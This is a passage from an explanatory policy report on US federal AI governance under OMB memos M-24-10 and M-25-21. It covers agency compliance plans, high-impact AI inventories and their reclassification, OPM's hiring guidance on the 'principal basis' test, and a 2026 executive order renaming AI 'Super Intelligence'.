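Some evidence supports this view. Agencies had needed extensions for 206 AI uses under the old rules, and the Stanford researchers had warned of "compliance theater". But neither White House document estimates the delay or cost that M-24-10 caused, or names a project it delayed. The fact sheet's examples include AI that helps doctors find lung nodules in veterans and helps a NASA rover navigate on Mars. Agencies were already using both, so the old memo had evidently not prevented these uses.

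M-24-10 was also less bureaucratic than the fact sheet implies. It told agencies to enforce the practices through existing approval processes wherever possible, and only about one in six uses in the 2024 inventories fell into the regulated classes.

Langevin objects to how much discretion M-25-21 gives each agency, accepting that agencies face different risks and should assess them differently, but worrying that they will also follow different procedures for waivers and safeguards. Large departments have the resources to develop good procedures, but smaller agencies may struggle, including some whose AI has the greatest effect on poor or marginalised people. Staff losses add to the problem. In 2025, 317,000 people left the federal workforce, and the cuts reached specialist digital teams.

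Discretion is only part of the explanation, since agencies also wrote very uneven plans under M-24-10, and Langevin acknowledges that inconsistency is an old problem. Still, OMB removed several fixed requirements that had made agencies easier to compare, such as the yearly review and the 30-day report on each determination.

Langevin also raises a civil rights objection, that the government has moved from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. One example in the article is REACH VET, a Veterans Affairs model that identifies veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. According to Langevin, the model explicitly includes race. M-24-10 required the department to find out whether such a model performed significantly worse for some groups. M-25-21 does not explicitly require that comparison, and appeals are a poor substitute here because a veteran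 whom the model overlooks receives no decision to appeal.

Discrimination law binds agencies whatever OMB writes, and M-25-21 requires them to obey it. But an agency that never measures disparities is less likely to discover that it has broken the law.

Contrary to Langevin, Brookings concluded that OMB had reinforced the existing framework instead of dismantling it. Brookings is right about the structure, because agencies still have to assess high-impact AI, oversee it and stop using it if it doesn't meet the minimum practices, and the strategies were about removing barriers under both presidents. The phrase "from risk management to adoption" therefore describes the tone of M-25-21 better than its rules.

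The phrase also doesn't show which requirements OMB cut. OMB kept most of the internal paperwork but removed much of what agencies owed to the people affected: notice, consultation, a human alternative and a check for unequal treatment. Removing those duties probably did little to speed up adoption across the government, because most of them had applied only to rights-impacting AI.

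## What agencies published and did under the 2025 memo

Compliance plans and AI strategies were due on 30 September 2025, and many of the largest agencies missed the date. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. It found neither document for nine CFO Act agencies, and only a strategy for two others, USDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That leaves about 13 of the 24 CFO Act agencies with a compliance plan, the document Congress requires. In 2024, all 24 published within weeks of the deadline.

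When FedScoop contacted the agencies with missing documents, NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown, which began on 1 October, the day after the deadline. The shutdown could have prolonged the delays, but it couldn't have caused agencies to miss the deadline. Justice and the Defense Department said they were working to post their documents.

FedScoop's count probably understates how many agencies eventually published. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, dated its plan and strategy 30 October, a month after the deadline. Langevin wrote in March 2026 that most of the plans had appeared in September and October.

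### A strategy and a plan

OMB had asked for the AI uses that mattered most to each agency's mission. *AI Strategy Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025) features two chatbots for the Department of Commerce, whose work includes forecasting the weather, granting patents and running the census. One is USAi, a General Services Administration (GSA) platform that gives federal staff access to several companies' language models. The other helps state, local and tribal governments use the software for a survey of their boundaries.

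OMB had also asked for an assessment of AI maturity. Epley, Commerce's chief information officer and Chief AI Officer, writes that the department "continually assesses its AI maturity goals", then reproduces OMB's list of required contents almost word for word. The strategy reports no assessment results. In it, Commerce also twice gives M-25-21 the title of M-24-10 and promises training in support of the Biden-era "AI Bill of Rights", probably because it adapted some of the text from older material.

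The strategy is more specific about training. Commerce planned an AI proficiency assessment, two core courses for all employees and quarterly progress reports from 2026. It also admitted that it had no department-wide funding dedicated to AI research. A reader could check these details later, unlike most of the document.

OPM's compliance plan is shorter and more useful. *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025) names three barriers: uneven access to secure development environments, fragmented purchasing, and limited knowledge of what AI the agency was using. OPM had built a cloud environment for developing AI to address the uneven access. It had also given generative AI assistants to all its "knowledge workers". Its guidance on generative AI was unfinished in 2024, but it had interim guidance by 2025.

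OPM's governance board reviews an impact assessment for each system, decides whether the system is high-impact and rules on requests for waivers. This is a clear procedure, but it doesn't quite match the memo:

- OPM lists the six kinds of interest that high-impact AI can affect, such as access to employment, but leaves out the test of whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.
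- An office can justify a waiver request by citing "technical or operational constraints". The memo allows a waiver only if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.
- OPM promises "periodic review" of waivers, while the memo requires the Chief AI Officer to certify each one every year.

The first omission made OPM's written test broader than OMB's. Eleven months later, OPM based its hiring advice almost entirely on those omitted words.

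### What had changed since 2024

FedScoop found that agencies mostly named the same barriers as in 2024: poor data, inadequate IT, too few specialists and too little money. The Department of Energy described its data and IT problems in almost the same words as it had then, including its complaint that staff could not use the latest AI tools until the tools passed a federal security review. GSA and Veterans Affairs also reused text.

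Readers can't tell from the reused wording whether the agency had tried anything in between, though an agency can fairly repeat itself if the problem remains. The Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security did better, listing barriers after having listed none in 2024.

Despite the barriers, more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies deployed a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

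Agencies developed different ways of finding high-impact uses. The Department of Transportation has a committee that reviews effects on safety, rights and security, and a mandatory database that tracks determinations and waivers. A working group at the Department of Energy wrote a checklist. The Department of Labor introduced an impact assessment form and continually reviews the completed forms. Three smaller agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, reported no high-impact uses but described how they would assess one.

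Seventeen of the 20 plans discussed waivers, though the SEC said only that it planned to develop a process. No agency reported granting one. Four agencies, including Labor and Veterans Affairs, said they had found no use that needed one. Agencies had little reason to seek waivers in autumn 2025 because they had until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place.

### High-impact AI in the inventories

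The shutdown also delayed the 2025 use case inventories, from 2 December to 28 January 2026. OMB's combined version, published in April, lists about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 percent more than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Its listed uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had left out.

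Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3 percent of the total. The equivalent share in 2024, for rights- and safety-impacting AI, was 16.5 percent. NASA's research projects account for some of the fall, but the share would have been only about 14 percent without NASA. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Health and Human Services again had the longest inventory and classified very few of its uses as high-impact.

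To see whether agencies had simply relabelled their old uses, Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years. Of the matched uses that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including software for triaging threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved the other way, into the high-impact category.

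Brookings could trace only 207 of the 351 uses from 2024, because many entries lack a permanent identifier. Most of those 207 stayed under the safeguards.

Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that the agencies determined were not. Agencies again commonly cited the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

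Brookings found that agencies' inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation. A blank field does not prove that the safeguard was missing, and agencies had first published these inventories before the practices were due. Even so, agencies were in a poor position a few months before the deadline to comply or stop using the AI.

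### The deadline of 3 April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the agencies' updated inventories.

| Agency | What FedScoop found in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
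| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| EPA | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
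| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not respond |

Veterans Affairs matters most in this table because it has so many of the high-impact uses. It evidently documented its safeguards because of the deadline, though the completed fields are self-reported. Reclassifying a use is not necessarily evasion, since a general-purpose office assistant, for example, probably should not have been classified as high-impact.

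FedScoop found one waiver in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. But it also classed the tool as not high-impact, in which case the review requirement did not apply and no waiver was needed. M-25-21 excludes contractor-run government laboratories such as Los Alamos, so the department may have been following the rules there voluntarily.

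Agencies had little need for waivers because determinations were much easier to make. The 110 determinations therefore show better than the waivers how agencies excluded AI from the rules.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. The update listed more than 50 high-impact uses and generally included their safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. But Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity tool for travellers was not high-impact, did not publish the justification that M-25-21 requires, and deleted the safeguard information it had published.

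Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the department said the tool had been operating since September 2025. Pilot status can exempt a tool from the minimum practices. ICE gave no reason for the change and removed the tool's safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress".

ICE also retired two high-impact tools. The "Hurricane Score", in use since 2019, rated how likely a noncitizen was to abscond. The other tool, in use only since January 2026, screened résumés.

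### How "principal basis" decides a hiring case

ICE had treated résumé screening as high-impact, but in August 2026 OPM advised agencies that they often need not do so. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for federal employment decisions, including "pre-employment screening". Yet *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) concludes that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is generally not high-impact. Kupor, OPM's director, wanted agencies to use more AI in hiring. OPM complained in a blog post, *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, that hiring takes 87 days on average and that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

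Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and an AI tool marks 250 of them as lacking the minimum qualifications. Under Kupor's approach, the agency first checks OMB's list, finds pre-employment screening on it, and presumes the tool is high-impact. The agency then asks what justifies each rejection.

The same software can fall inside or outside the category, depending on how an official uses it. If the official reads the applications, checks them against the job's requirements and rejects people on that evidence, the AI output is not a principal basis for the decision and the tool falls outside the category. If the official only approves the AI's list, the output is a principal basis, and the agency must apply the minimum practices or obtain a waiver.

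This is how Kupor reconciles the advice with OMB's rule that a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees it. A signature is not enough, because the test is "functional, not formal". The memo applies the same reasoning to other parts of hiring:

| Use of AI | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | An official independently reviews and revises the draft | An official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
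| Checking applicants' eligibility | An official reviews the underlying documents and bases the decision on them | Officials approve the output without that review |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can review how the AI reached the score |
| Checking a file before a job offer | The AI flags administrative problems, and staff verify any flag that could exclude someone | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |

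Kupor goes beyond a literal reading of M-25-21 by expecting an official to document the facts and send the determination to the Chief AI Officer even when the AI is not a principal basis for a decision. Kupor also supplies sample wording for the determination.

Properly checking all 400 applications reduces the time the AI saves, but if the official trusts the AI's summaries instead, the tool becomes high-impact. Under Kupor's conditions, the official must review the whole package, but agencies should also establish the AI's accuracy through sampling, enough to support the official's "reliance". An agency could read the sampling condition as permission to check only some of the files closely.

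Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still be exempt from the safeguards. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best experience could sway even a conscientious official. Testing and monitoring are most likely to reveal such an omission, but an agency that makes the determination no longer has to do either under M-25-21. It still has other duties, such as validating hiring criteria and checking that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly.

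The advice does not bind agencies. Kupor describes it as OPM's view and says that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. But agencies had good reason to follow it, since OPM runs federal hiring policy and developed the advice in consultation with OMB.

### Human review after the staff cuts

Kupor's reasoning depends on agencies having people to do the reviewing. On 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at USDA, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

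Rojas proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and letting them work alone only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. These are mostly security controls, which can stop an agent from reaching the wrong database but don't show whether it has wrongly refused somebody a loan.

The remarks concerned AI tasks in general, and one IT manager does not set USDA policy. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans involved. If Rojas is right about resources, agencies will find it harder to use the exemption Kupor describes. If no one independently reviews an AI output that settles a hiring decision, that output becomes the principal basis for the decision. The use is then high-impact, and M-25-21 requires human oversight anyway.

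### "Super intelligence" and the next plans

On 29 September 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents and on websites, according to a National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIH kept an existing statutory definition of AI and changed only the name.

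The EPA has retitled its AI compliance plan a "Super Intelligence Compliance Plan" on its website but has not written a new one. Its *SI Compliance Plan* page, last updated three days after the order, links to the same AI plan and strategy from October 2025. The EPA does not explain the new title, but the order is almost certainly the reason. The page also describes M-25-21 as requiring "Chief SI Officers", a term that does not appear in the memo.

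Other agencies have applied the order unevenly. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the old terms in legal language and historical records. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still using "AI".

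The order did not change which systems the memo covers. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, wrote that the order left existing legal definitions alone for now. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. A new definition could eventually affect the plans if Congress or OMB adopted it, since many of the simple systems M-25-21 covers are far from superintelligent in the ordinary sense.

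M-25-21 appears to remain in force unchanged. An executive order about terminology does not count as an update to the memo, so the next compliance plans are due around 30 September 2027 under OMB's two-year schedule. GAO gives 3 April 2027 as the date of the next revision. If OMB updates the memo that day, the agencies' 180-day deadline will also fall on 30 September. An earlier update would make the plans due sooner. The CFO Act agencies do not have to produce a new strategy unless OMB asks for one.
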